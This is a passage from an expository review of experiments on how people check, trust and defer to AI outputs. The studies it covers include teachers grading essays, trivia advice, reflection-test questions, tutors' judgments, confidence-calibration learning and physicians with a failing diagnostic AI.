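The effect for harsh scores was clear among teachers younger than 51, those with postgraduate degrees, humanities teachers and those confident with technology. It was small and statistically uncertain among their counterparts. Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans* describes the younger, more educated and more tech-confident teachers as the least likely to challenge a harsh AI grade. The paper, however, notes that the estimates for some of these groups overlap and advises caution in interpreting the differences.

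### Poor opinions of the AI grader

After entering a grade, the teachers rated the AI or human colleague that had given the first score on ability, intent, fairness, responsibility and how well the teachers understood the reasoning behind the score. They rated the AI well below the human colleague. The largest gaps, around two points on a scale from −5 to +5, appeared when the first score was lenient, and ability and responsibility were among them. When the first score was harsh, the teachers also rated the AI as less able, but by a smaller margin.

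The teachers were lukewarm about AI grading. On average, they were almost exactly neutral on whether AI can grade fairly, and their willingness to let it grade averaged −1.03. Nearly half still used generative AI at least weekly to prepare lessons. Megalokonomou told Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, that distrust had not made the teachers more vigilant.

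Goulas and colleagues suggest that harshness makes a grader seem competent, so teachers change a strict AI's score less. They tested this with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate factor. They attributed about 73% of the AI label's effect on harsh scores to perceived ability and 47% to perceived responsibility. The two shares overlap because they were estimated separately.

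This explanation conflicts with the ratings. A mediation estimate multiplies the label's effect on the ability rating by the relation between that rating and the remaining error. If the AI label lowered the rating, as Goulas and colleagues report, the product can be positive only if teachers who rated the grader as less able left more of the error. Teachers who deferred to a machine because it seemed competent would show the opposite pattern. Teachers also rated the grader after grading, so they may have adjusted their opinion of it to fit the grades they had just given. The evidence that the label changed the grades is much stronger, because the researchers assigned the labels at random.

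### Trusting summaries without checking them

Some people say they trust AI work they have not checked. In *Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026) tested a tool for systematic literature reviews, which gather and assess the research on a question using a documented method. Language models in the tool draft search terms, summaries and a report. The researcher must approve the search, choose the papers and validate the final report.

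Sixty-three people, mostly students and researchers in software engineering, used an AI tool for about 15 minutes and then rated how far they trusted its summaries and reports "without additional human checking". On a five-point scale, 22 answered 4 or 5, 22 chose the midpoint, and 19 answered 1 or 2. Islam and colleagues conclude that about a third would accept the summaries unchecked.

The question was about trust, however, and Islam and colleagues did not observe whether those 22 people skipped any checks. No one completed a full review, where an error in a summary might have had consequences. People who reported more trust also expected to save more time, which Islam and colleagues take as a sign of a generally favourable attitude to AI. The finding is still a concern for a design that relies on required approvals, since a person can click to approve a report without checking it.

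People therefore don't always set strict standards for AI when asked, and those who work with it are not always lenient. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that professional radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight and did not perform better with them on average. The Danish survey and the Greek experiment also involved different professions and tasks, so they don't show that the same people demand more of a machine and then excuse its errors.

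### Rates, effort and objectivity

People who set a strict limit in a survey may check leniently without contradicting themselves, because the limit is a rate, whereas a reviewer decides on one output at a time. Suppose a department will accept errors in at most 6.8% of its reports and uses an AI that gets 10% wrong. A checker who catches only four in ten of those errors leaves 6% of the reports wrong, which is within the limit even though she missed most of the errors. A researcher could test whether people reason this way by asking them for a maximum error rate and then having them check outputs with a known share of errors. The difference between rates and single cases can't explain what the Greek teachers did, because every teacher judged a single case and only the label differed.

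The effort of correcting an output is central to Kocielnik and colleagues' account of the email assistant, but it can't explain the label's effect, because changing a 5 to an 8 takes the same work whether or not the 5 came from an AI. The effort of checking might explain it, if teachers who saw the AI label read the list of correct and incorrect answers less carefully. Goulas and colleagues argue that the experiment isolated reluctance to override the AI because the list made the fair grade easy to work out, but that holds only if teachers read the list with equal care under both labels.

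Teachers may also see a machine as more objective. They might suspect a colleague of marking a student down out of irritation, but they would not suspect software of it. This fits the result for harsh scores, yet the teachers rated the AI as less fair than the colleague. The differences between subjects also give this explanation little support. One teacher commented that AI is fair and accurate in science subjects but not good at grading the humanities, yet the label had its clearest effect among humanities teachers. The explanation would fit better if people expect machines to be strict, so that a low mark looks normal and a generous one looks like a fault, but the experiment did not measure that expectation.

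Every score in the experiment was wrong, so teachers had no correct scores to reject by mistake. Without those false alarms, we can't tell from the results whether the AI label changed the teachers' sensitivity or their acceptance threshold. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2025), in *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading*, registered a further experiment that compares how teachers respond to good and bad AI advice and tests whether context and explanations help them distinguish the two.

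## Judging an output against one's own knowledge

The teachers in the Greek experiment could work out the fair grade from a list of marked answers. Without such a list, people rely on what they remember or would have guessed, and how well that works depends largely on whether they expected anything in particular.

### Expectation and mismatch

Suppose the analyst reads in a summary that a client's sales rose by 40% last year. She remembers growth of about 4%, so the figure seems odd and she checks the accounts. If the summary had given 4%, she would have read on. On this view, she compares each claim with a rough expectation, which takes almost no effort, and examines it closely only if the two clash.

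The idea comes from psychological theories that distinguish quick, intuitive thinking from slow, deliberate reasoning. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) cites the psychologist Jonathan Evans, who held that people rely on quick judgments by default and reason carefully only when they detect a conflict or feel uncertain. Shaw and Nave suggest that an AI output can prompt harder thought if it violates expectations or reads awkwardly.

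When the summary contradicts what the analyst remembers, either could be wrong. If she misremembers the growth rate, she will query a correct figure. Agreement can also mislead her, because she and the model may both have taken the 4% from the same mistaken press release. If she has never heard of the client, 40% and 4% look equally reasonable, so she will query neither.

People can spot some contradictions without outside knowledge, such as table figures that don't add up to the total. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, describe earlier work by Morrison and colleagues in which people were more likely to question an AI's decision when its written and visual explanations contradicted each other. But when a correct decision came with a flawed explanation, most people tried to reconcile the two rather than immediately doubting the decision.

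Few experiments provide direct evidence for the whole sequence, because most record a person's final answer but not what they expected beforehand. The results still help show where the comparison fails.

### Questions with no expected answer

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five online experiments with 3,132 participants. All participants got the same six questions about visual details few people would remember from films, such as what vehicle Monica drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose questions that the language model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got wrong.

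Some participants had no AI. Others could request the model's answer to each question, except in the last experiment, where they saw it automatically. From the second experiment on, the model's answers came from a stored set of three per question. In the last three experiments, the researchers also paid some participants 10 cents for each correct answer and deducted 10 cents for each wrong one. These participants neither gained nor lost money when they declined to answer.

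| Experiment | Payment for accuracy | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: live model | No | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 2: stored answers | No | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 3: confidence ratings added | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 3: confidence ratings added | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 4: payment rule repeated each time | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
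| 4: payment rule repeated each time | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 5: answers shown automatically | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 5: answers shown automatically | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Participants with access to the model almost stopped answering "I don't know". The largest drop, from 44% to 3%, came in the second experiment. Across the unpaid groups in the last three experiments, accuracy fell from 27.5% to 9.2%. In the one experiment that measured confidence, unpaid participants' average confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9 on a 0–100 scale.

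The participants' accuracy of 9.2% is about what they would have scored by copying every stored answer. The scoring key accepts one of the 18 stored answers, that the turtle in *Momo* is green, and arguably a second, that the team in *Bend It Like Beckham* wears white with dark blue trim. Copying all of them would therefore score between 6% and 11% on average. The participants' own knowledge of the films added little to their scores.

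Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that some people gave up answers they knew or could have reached, since the groups with AI answered more questions but got fewer right. A participant might remember a Toyota, read "Fiat 500" and defer to the model despite the conflict, or might request the answer before trying to remember anything and so notice no conflict. The second may have been common, since unpaid participants requested advice on more than five of the six questions when it was optional, but the experiments did not record what people thought before they saw the advice.

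The researchers also argue that accepting the advice can't have been sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the advice was nearly always wrong. This seems too strong. Whether delegation is sensible depends on what a person has reason to believe, and participants didn't know the questions were chosen to make the model fail. Someone whose chatbot usually answers film questions correctly has good reason to trust its answer over a vague hunch. The rise in confidence is harder to defend for a detail as obscure as Monica's car, but even that might come from past experience with better answers.

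These results also don't measure how often AI gives wrong answers in ordinary use. Marcoccia and colleagues tried the same questions on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All three failed the question about Monica's car but often answered the others correctly. No one has yet tested whether people stop answering "I don't know" as readily when the advice is usually correct.

### Plausibility in place of correctness

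A reader with no particular answer in mind can still judge whether one sounds right. One of the stored answers about Monica's car describes a 2007 Fiat 500 that reflects her "practical and resourceful nature" during a chaotic road trip. If a friend said this, the detail would suggest they had seen the film, because people seldom invent so much about something so trivial. A language model produces such detail whether or not it has the facts, so it is poor evidence that the answer is correct.

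Plausibility helps a checker only if wrong answers tend to look less plausible than right ones. Otherwise, someone who judges by plausibility alone can't tell them apart (d' is zero) and needs other evidence, such as a source.

In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) tested four chatbots and asked them about events and documents that did not exist, including an AI and democracy summit in Brussels in April 2025. Google's Gemini described the summit's outcomes and cited credible references on related topics, none of which covered the event. A reader who only checked that the references existed would have found nothing wrong. As the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on surface features and accepted well-written wrong answers as credible. They also confused correctness with other qualities, such as relevance and consistency. The study had only three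 evaluators, all from the research team, so it can't show how common the problem is.

*New sources of inaccuracy*, a conceptual article on AI hallucinations (confident but false outputs), suggests that an authoritative tone may lead people to trust an output or think about it less carefully. This is plausible, but the film experiments don't test it, because all the advice was fluent. To isolate the effect of fluency, researchers would have to give people the same wrong answer in polished and in clumsy prose.

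### Wrong answers that feel right

People can also accept wrong answers to questions they are able to solve. Shaw and Nave ran three experiments with 1,372 people, using seven questions from a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test. Each question in the test has an intuitive but wrong answer. In the best-known question of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

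In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot built on GPT-4o. For each question, hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the correct answer or the intuitive wrong one, at random, with a short explanation. People with access to the chatbot consulted it on just over half of the questions. When they did, they followed correct advice 92.7% of the time and faulty advice 79.8% of the time.

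Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. But people often reach the same faulty answers by themselves. Participants without the chatbot got only 45.8% of the questions right, so some of those who "followed" faulty advice would have given the same answer anyway. The chatbot's answer matched their own first thought, and nothing prompted them to look further.

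Accuracy across all questions, whether or not people consulted the chatbot, is a better measure of its effect. Participants got 71.0% right when the chatbot was set to be correct and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. The faulty version lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points compared with working alone. If both versions were equally common, people with the chatbot averaged about 51%, slightly more than those without it, though the chatbot changed which questions they got wrong.

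Access also made people more confident. Those with access rated their confidence at 77.0% on average, compared with 65.3% among those who worked alone, and their confidence did not fall reliably as the number of faulty answers increased.

The second experiment limited some participants to 30 seconds per question. They followed faulty advice 72.3% of the time, compared with 74.6% among those with no limit. Those with no limit apparently didn't use the extra time to find the chatbot's errors, which fits the idea that people look closely only when something seems wrong.

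In both experiments, people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow the faulty advice. People who scored higher on a short intelligence test resisted it better in the first experiment but not in the second.

As with the film questions, the researchers planted the errors. The 79.8% is the share of those errors that people accepted after choosing to consult the chatbot, so it can't be used to estimate how many wrong answers people accept from chatbots in general.

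### What payment and feedback change

The payment rule in the film experiments made answering worthwhile only for participants who thought they were more likely to be right than wrong. At the rates in the table, paid participants with AI would lose between 36 and 39 cents over the six questions, while those without it would lose between 3 and 7 cents. About half of the extra loss came from declining less often and the rest from getting fewer answers right.

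Payment made people more cautious. In the two experiments where they could choose whether to get advice, payment reduced requests by about half a question in one and three-quarters of a question in the other, and people got more answers right. Part of that gain could have come from looking up answers elsewhere, which Marcoccia and colleagues did not record. They had predicted that access to AI would weaken the effect of payment on how often people answered "I don't know", but they found no reliable sign of this. Payment raised that rate a little or not at all, with or without AI.

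In their third experiment, Shaw and Nave gave some participants 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and told them after each question whether they had been right. These participants overrode 42.3% of the faulty AI answers they saw, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They also followed correct AI answers more often, 92.2% of the time compared with 87.6%.

If overriding an answer counts as flagging it as wrong, these rates give a d' (sensitivity) of about 0.3 in the control group and 1.2 with payment and feedback, while c (the bias against flagging) falls only from about 1.0 to 0.8. The estimates are rough because they pool many people's answers, but they suggest that participants got better at telling wrong answers from right ones and did not simply become more suspicious.

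Because participants received payment and feedback together, the experiment can't show which of them mattered. The results may also differ from those of the film experiments because of the kind of question asked. People can find the mistake in the bat-and-ball problem by redoing the arithmetic, but they can't work out the make of a car in a film they have never seen.

### Overruling correct advice

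People with firm expectations can reject good advice. Agarwal and colleagues compared radiologists' judgments with those of an ideal reasoner who combines the radiologist's own assessment with the AI's prediction, and found that the radiologists gave the AI too little weight. Suppose a radiologist thinks the chance of disease is 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and the AI's prediction is independent evidence that should multiply those odds by 4. The chance should rise to 50%. A radiologist who gives the AI's evidence half its proper weight multiplies the odds by only 2 and arrives at 33%.

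The radiologists also made a mistake that can have the opposite effect. They treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same image. If a shadow misleads both, their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement between two independent witnesses. Someone who finds that a summary matches what they already thought can make the same mistake.

Chen and colleagues compared 47 trained tutors (average age 22) with 48 people recruited online. Participants judged whether a tutor's praise of a student was effective, meaning it was specific and credited effort over ability. They judged 20 responses without AI and 20 in each of several conditions with suggestions from GPT-4, which were correct 80% of the time. In one condition they saw only GPT-4's verdict, and in another they also saw its written reasoning.

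Without AI, the tutors got 69.6% right and the online recruits 71.4%. With the AI's verdict, the tutors got 70.3% and the recruits 74.2%. The difference between the groups could be due to chance. Either group would have scored 80% by accepting every suggestion. Because each judgment was yes or no, we can work out from the errors how often people rejected suggestions, and we can use the formulas for sensitivity (d') and response bias (c).

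| Group and condition | Wrong suggestions rejected | Correct suggestions rejected | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutors, verdict only | 34.0% | 20.6% | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Recruits, verdict only | 24.5% | 13.4% | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Tutors, verdict and reasoning | 25.0% | 15.6% | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Recruits, verdict and reasoning | 20.3% | 11.5% | 0.4 | 1.0 |

When shown only the AI's verdict, tutors rejected more wrong suggestions than recruits did, but also more correct ones. They were more willing to reject suggestions in general, but about equally able to tell correct ones from wrong ones. If these rates stayed the same, the tutors' scepticism would lead to more correct decisions than the recruits made only with an AI that was right less than about 57% of the time.

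Written reasoning made both groups more likely to accept suggestions, whether right or wrong. It did not reliably improve accuracy, and the tutors' average time per item rose from about 6 seconds to 10. The reasoning seems to have mainly persuaded people, although in principle it also gave them more to check against what they knew.

The tutors' results may look worse than they should, because the correct answers were a matter of expert opinion. Two senior tutors labelled the responses, and a learning scientist settled their disagreements. A tutor who rejected a "correct" suggestion may have had a defensible view of what good praise is.

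### What expertise protects against

Expertise helps people catch an error when they know something specific that the error contradicts. A tutor who knows that praise should credit effort can object to "you're so clever" at once. General tutoring experience is less useful, and the tutors in this experiment did no better than the recruits even without AI. Their experience seems to have made them more confident about disagreeing without giving them more of the knowledge they needed to disagree usefully.

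Expertise also offers little protection against errors that experts tend to make themselves. Without seeing any suggestions, the tutors were wrong on 52% of the responses that GPT-4 got wrong, but on only 25% of those it got right. The cases that were hard for the model were often hard for the tutors too, so they were less reliable on the responses where the model needed correcting. A checker with the same overall accuracy, but whose errors were unrelated to the model's, would catch more of the model's errors.

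Seeing the suggestion before deciding may weaken the check further. If the tutors had judged each response alone and then compared their verdict with GPT-4's, they would have disagreed with 48% of its wrong suggestions and 25% of its correct ones, which gives a d' of about 0.6. When they saw GPT-4's verdict first, d' was about 0.4. The gap is small and the responses differed between conditions, so this is only weak evidence that people compare better after forming their own view. The film experiments are consistent with this, but they didn't test the order either.

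Some errors can be hard to notice because nothing on the page contradicts what the reader knows. An expert may notice a wrong figure in a summary but miss that the summary omits a lawsuit, unless she asks herself what should be there. Silent defects in code are hard to notice for a similar reason, since the code runs normally and produces a wrong result only in unusual cases.

### From one answer to the next

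When people can't judge an answer directly, they can ask whether the system is likely to be good at that kind of question, usually by inferring from answers they could judge. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected about 19,000 examples of such inferences across 79 tasks. People learned whether a question had been answered correctly and then judged whether the same respondent would get another question right.

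People inferred from performance on one task how well a system would do on another, and they did so in consistent ways that a computer model could learn to predict. Such inferences are reasonable about people, since someone who can explain a difficult theorem can almost certainly count the words in a paragraph. A language model may explain the theorem correctly and still miscount the words. A user who has checked the explanation then accepts the word count without checking it.

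Vafa and colleagues found that, when mistakes have serious consequences, a more capable model such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker models on the questions people would choose to give it. A weak model fails often enough that people use it only where they are fairly sure of it. A stronger model makes them confident about related questions, some of which it gets wrong. GPT-4 is now old, and the particular questions on which people misjudge models have presumably changed, but the problem would persist in any system whose strengths and weaknesses are grouped differently from a person's.

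Engadget's *Advanced AI chatbots are less likely to admit they don't have all the answers* reports a study of earlier chatbots in which volunteers typically mistook between 10% and 40% of wrong answers for right ones. The researchers recommended that developers make models more reliable on easy questions and have them decline complex ones, so that people could learn where a model is safe to use. Such a model would better match the inferences people already make. It might also preserve some of the "I don't know" responses that disappeared in the film experiments, because people have no answer to copy when a model declines.

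## How people learn how far to trust a system

Someone who uses the same system every day can judge it by its record as well as by the answer on the screen. Psychologists often describe learning from such a record as a running estimate. A person expects a result, sees what happens, and shifts the expectation by part of the difference. For trust, the estimate is how likely the system is to be right. A person whose estimate is too high will accept answers too readily and miss more errors. The estimate can move towards the system's real accuracy only if the person finds out which answers were right.

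### A formula for updating trust

Some systems state how confident they are in each answer, and users have to work out what the figure is worth. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, describe this with a formula that relates the stated confidence, c, to the person's belief that the answer is right, v:

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c))

log(c / (1 − c)) is the log-odds of c, which is zero when c is 50%, positive above that and negative below it. Baseline trust, b, determines how far the person believes an answer with a stated confidence of 50%. The slope, w, is how much the stated confidence affects their belief. Someone with a b of 0 and a w of 1 believes each answer exactly as much as its stated confidence. Someone with a w of 0 ignores the stated confidence, and someone with a negative w thinks that confident answers are more likely to be wrong.

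The person then learns the outcome, g, which is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. The difference between the outcome and the belief, g − v, is the prediction error, and it changes both quantities:

new b = b + α × (g − v)

new w = w + α × (g − v) × log(c / (1 − c))

The learning rate, α, lies between 0 and 1 and sets how strongly people react to a surprise. Li and Steyvers estimate four rates for each person, because b and w can change at different speeds and people may react differently to right and wrong answers. The rule is a version of one that psychologists use to explain Pavlovian conditioning.

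Li and Steyvers estimate that people start with an average b of 0.60. At that value, a person gives an answer with a stated confidence of 50% a 65% chance of being right. If the answer is wrong and α is 0.18 (a value chosen here only for illustration), the prediction error is about −0.65, so b falls by 0.12 to 0.48, and the person gives the next such answer about a 62% chance. A right answer would have raised that chance only to 66%, because it would have been less surprising.

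A confident mistake has a larger effect. People start with an average w of 0.69, so their belief in an answer stated at 90% confidence is about 89%. If that answer is wrong, and α is the same for b and w, their belief in the next such answer drops to about 76%. The slope w falls by half, to 0.34, which means they pay less attention to stated confidence in general. Their belief in an answer stated at only 10% confidence therefore rises from 29% to 43%.

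### Fifty judgments with immediate feedback

Li and Steyvers tested the formula on 200 people recruited online. On each of 50 trials, participants watched coloured dots move for one second, then saw which colour an AI said had the most dots and how confident it was. They judged whether the AI was right, found out at once, and earned a cent if they judged correctly. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so participants could succeed only by learning what the AI's confidence meant.

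The AI was right half the time in all four conditions, but its stated confidence meant something different in each.

| Condition | What the stated confidence meant | Participants' accuracy, trials 1–10 | Participants' accuracy, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Answers above 50% were mostly right | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | Answers had to be above about 75% to be mostly right | 55% | 87% |
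| Underconfident | Answers above about 25% were mostly right | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | The higher the confidence, the more likely the answer was wrong | 42% | 69% |

In the standard condition, the share of wrong answers participants caught rose from 52% to 82%, while the share of correct answers they flagged by mistake fell from 28% to 10%. By the earlier formulas, their sensitivity (d') rose from about 0.6 to 2.2. They had learned to tell right answers from wrong ones, not just to be more suspicious of the AI in general.

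Participants with the overconfident AI learned to discount its claims. Their average b fell from 0.62 to −1.9 and their w rose to nearly 3, so by the end they treated a stated confidence of about two-thirds as an even chance of being correct. The stated confidence that actually matched an even chance was about three-quarters.

Reversed confidence was much harder to learn. In that condition, 44% of participants got no more than 60% of the last 20 trials right, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other conditions. These non-learners ended with an estimated w near zero, meaning they had stopped believing the confidence figures but had not worked out that they should interpret them in reverse. The successful learners ended with a w of about −2.2. Li and Steyvers attribute the difference to learning rates. After the AI made a mistake, the learners updated w at a rate of 0.50 and the non-learners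 at 0.015. This describes the difference more than it explains it, since anyone who doesn't learn will have a low estimated rate.

The learning rule requires the outcome g after every answer. Without g there is no prediction error, so b and w do not change. A user could substitute their own opinion for the missing outcome, but then every error they fail to recognise counts as a success. Li and Steyvers expect learning to be harder when feedback is late or missing, but they did not test this.

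### The same assistant with and without feedback

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, compared people who received feedback with people who didn't. In their four experiments, participants answered 30 difficult two-option questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and said how confident they were. One question asked whether the Earth, shrunk to the size of a billiard ball, would be smoother than the ball. They then discussed five of their answers with an advisor, for up to five minutes each, and answered again.

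In the first three experiments, the advisor was usually GPT-4.5, instructed to argue for whichever answer the researchers assigned. Depending on the group, it argued for the correct answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. In the fifth conversation, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers counted how many people switched to its answer.

The 123 students in the first experiment learned the correct answer after each conversation. For the fifth conversation, the researchers chose a question on which the student had been very unsure. When the assistant had been right in all four earlier conversations, 95% of students switched answers. When it had been right in half of them, 80% switched, and when it had been wrong in all of them, 61% did. Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance, given how unsure they were, so four errors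 in a row weakened the assistant's influence but did not end it. Students rated the reliability of the assistant that had always been wrong at 2.5 out of 7, compared with 4.1 for the one that had always been right. They thought the errors were about as likely to be honest mistakes as the result of an instruction to mislead them.

The second experiment repeated the first with 128 students but no feedback. The assistant's record then made no visible difference. The switching rate was 90% if the assistant had always been right, 88% if it had been right half the time and 89% if it had always been wrong.

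Jones and colleagues had run the first two experiments at different times, so in the third they randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not. They also made the fifth question a harder test for the assistant by using the one that each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average. The assistant always argued for the wrong answer on this question. Some students had a conversation with it, while others saw only a one-line hint that named an answer without giving reasons.

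| Form of advice | Feedback after each answer | Switched to the wrong answer, assistant previously always right | Switched to the wrong answer, assistant previously always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation | No | 38% | 48% |
| Hint | Yes | 25% | 6% |
| Hint | No | 19% | 16% |

When students got feedback, they followed the assistant with the good record about three times as often as the one with the bad record. Without feedback, the consistently wrong assistant persuaded slightly more students than the one with the good record, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

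With feedback, 67% of students gave up a correct answer to follow the reliable assistant's first mistake, compared with 38% without feedback. The 67% is good evidence that people learn from feedback, which had accurately shown these students that the assistant was right on all four earlier questions. The researchers had also chosen those four questions so that each student had answered two of them confidently and wrongly. Students who learned this from the feedback had good reason to doubt their fifth answer too, which may partly explain why feedback made the assistant more persuasive.

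### Noticing errors without losing trust

Students without feedback resisted some of the false advice. When the assistant disagreed with them during the first four conversations of the third experiment, they accepted its answer 81% of the time if it was true and 48% of the time if it was false. Students whose assistant was always wrong rejected about half of its answers in these disagreements, yet in the fifth conversation they were no more resistant to it than students whose assistant had always been right. In terms of the learning rule, they rejected answers without recording them as failures. Jones and colleagues suggest that people felt sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable.

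Participants' opinions of the assistant changed slightly more than their behaviour. Students in the second experiment reported fewer errors from the assistant that had always been right, but they relied on all three versions equally. Lee and See described this gap between trust and reliance, and here a more accurate opinion did not lead to better decisions.

Without feedback, people could rely on their own knowledge to judge the AI only when they were confident. Across the four experiments, arguing for the truth gave the AI almost no advantage when people were 50% sure of their answer, but an advantage of about 17 percentage points when they were 90% sure. But even strong confidence was a poor guide on these questions, since 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. Jones and colleagues did not pay anyone for accuracy, and people with more to lose might have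 defended their answers harder.

### The starting point, and a comparison with human advisors

In the fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues recruited adults online and gave each either GPT-5 or another participant as an advisor. Both kinds of advisor had the same instructions to persuade. Everyone who received advice also got feedback, and the advisor was right in either all or half of the first four conversations. Over all five conversations, people ended up agreeing with the AI 83% of the time and with the human 65% of the time, including cases where they had agreed from the start.

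A good record helped the AI much more than it helped human advisors. In the fifth conversation, the AI persuaded 90% of people if it had always been right and 55% if it had been right half the time. Human advisors with the same records persuaded 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance.

Jones and colleagues describe this as greater trust in the AI than in people, but the human advisors were also worse at explaining. Even when they had to argue for the correct answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the AI, and their messages were about a quarter as long. One advisor argued for a right answer by claiming that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall, which gave the listener little reason to credit the advisor for it. The researchers didn't tell participants whether their advisor was a person. Nearly everyone who talked to the AI recognised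 that it was an AI, while those who talked to a person guessed no better than chance. A human expert might well have done better than these advisors, who had often got the questions wrong themselves.

When the AI disagreed with people in the first conversation, it persuaded them 83% of the time, compared with 50% for human advisors. A perfect record raised the AI's figure only to 90%, which is not a reliable increase, so Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in these systems starts high and is lost rather than gained. This comparison probably understates the gain, because the AI argued for the truth more often in the first conversation than in the last. When they adjusted for this in a further analysis, a perfect record raised the figure from 74% to 90%. Even so, people had most of this trust before the AI had any track record. Li and Steyvers' participants also trusted their AI somewhat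 too much at first, giving a 65% chance of being correct to answers with a stated confidence of 50%.

If people start with high trust in a system and get no feedback, they keep that trust, so they trust a poor system as much as a good one.

### Forty heart sounds and a failing AI

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students would notice an AI system failing badly. Each participant listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified them as normal or abnormal with advice from the AI. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. It was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. In that last block, the sound and the visual display also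 came from different recordings, as a further sign that something was wrong. In the procedure the paper describes, participants did not learn the correct answers as they went along.

Half of the physicians saw the AI's recommendation before they classified each sound. The other half first classified each sound alone, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers expected the second group to resist the AI's errors better.

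The physicians' average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the last block, the AI was always wrong and there were only two possible answers, so the physicians still agreed with the AI in the 42% of cases they got wrong. Those who saw the recommendation first got 65% right in that block, and those who judged first got 52% right. The spread of the scores suggests that this gap could be due to chance, but there is no sign that judging first helped.

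In the group that judged first, the physicians' unaided accuracy did not fall over the four blocks, and from the second block on it was higher than their accuracy after seeing the AI's advice. Their errors often came from hearing the sound correctly and then changing their answer. Even so, their confidence in their unaided judgments had dropped clearly by the third block, whereas their trust in the AI had dropped clearly only by the fourth. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the physicians doubted themselves before they doubted the AI.

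That doubt is reasonable for a single case. Suppose a physician is right 75% of the time alone and the AI really is right 96% of the time, with unrelated errors. When the two disagree, the odds are 8 to 1 that the AI is right:

(0.96 × 0.25) / (0.04 × 0.75) = 8

But they should disagree on only 27% of cases. With an AI that is always wrong, the same physician would disagree on 75%. A physician who kept count could have become suspicious within a few recordings, without learning a single correct answer. Deferring case by case hides this pattern, because each disagreement looks like another mistake by the physician.

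Few of the physicians seem to have noticed that the AI had become less reliable. After the experiment, only six of the 48, three in each group, reported the change without prompting. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, 18 said it had become less reliable, ten from the group that saw the AI's advice first and eight from the group that judged first. The question itself may have suggested the idea to some of them. Trust ratings fell slightly, from 3.40 to 3.03, so some physicians may have sensed a change that they couldn't describe.

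The blocks always came in the same order, so tiredness may have contributed to the decline. The mismatched display also makes the last block hard to interpret, and the physicians had none of the other information they would get from examining a patient. On the other hand, few real systems go from 90% to 0% within 40 cases, and a slower decline would presumably be harder to notice.

### Visible corrections and advance warnings

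If people can't check a system's answers, its designers might try to show them when it does well. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, asked 157 people to play a student planning a semester with a human advisor. In half of the versions of this scenario, the advisor overlooked an invalid course. The advisor then caught the mistake by checking the rule book, or an AI assistant caught it, either automatically or when the advisor consulted the assistant. Every participant ended up with a valid schedule.

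The mistake lowered people's trust in the advisor and their willingness to use the advisor again. But people who watched the AI catch the mistake did not trust the AI reliably more than people whose advisor made no mistake. Kim and colleagues think participants held the advisor responsible for the outcome, though they did not ask about responsibility directly.

The learning rule suggests another reason. If someone already gives the AI a 90% chance of being right, a success produces a prediction error of only 0.1, while a failure would produce one of −0.9. The AI in this study was always right, so people never saw it fail. Each person also did the task only once, and the study was too small to rule out a modest gain in trust.

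Designers could instead tell people in advance where a system is weak. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* with 418 people in the UK, who rated an AI's predictions for 15 images of skin lesions. Each prediction came with a melanoma score, a reliability score and a map of the areas that influenced the result. Beforehand, four groups saw either no example predictions, confident ones, unconfident ones or one of each. A fifth group saw one of each and also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could change the prediction considerably.

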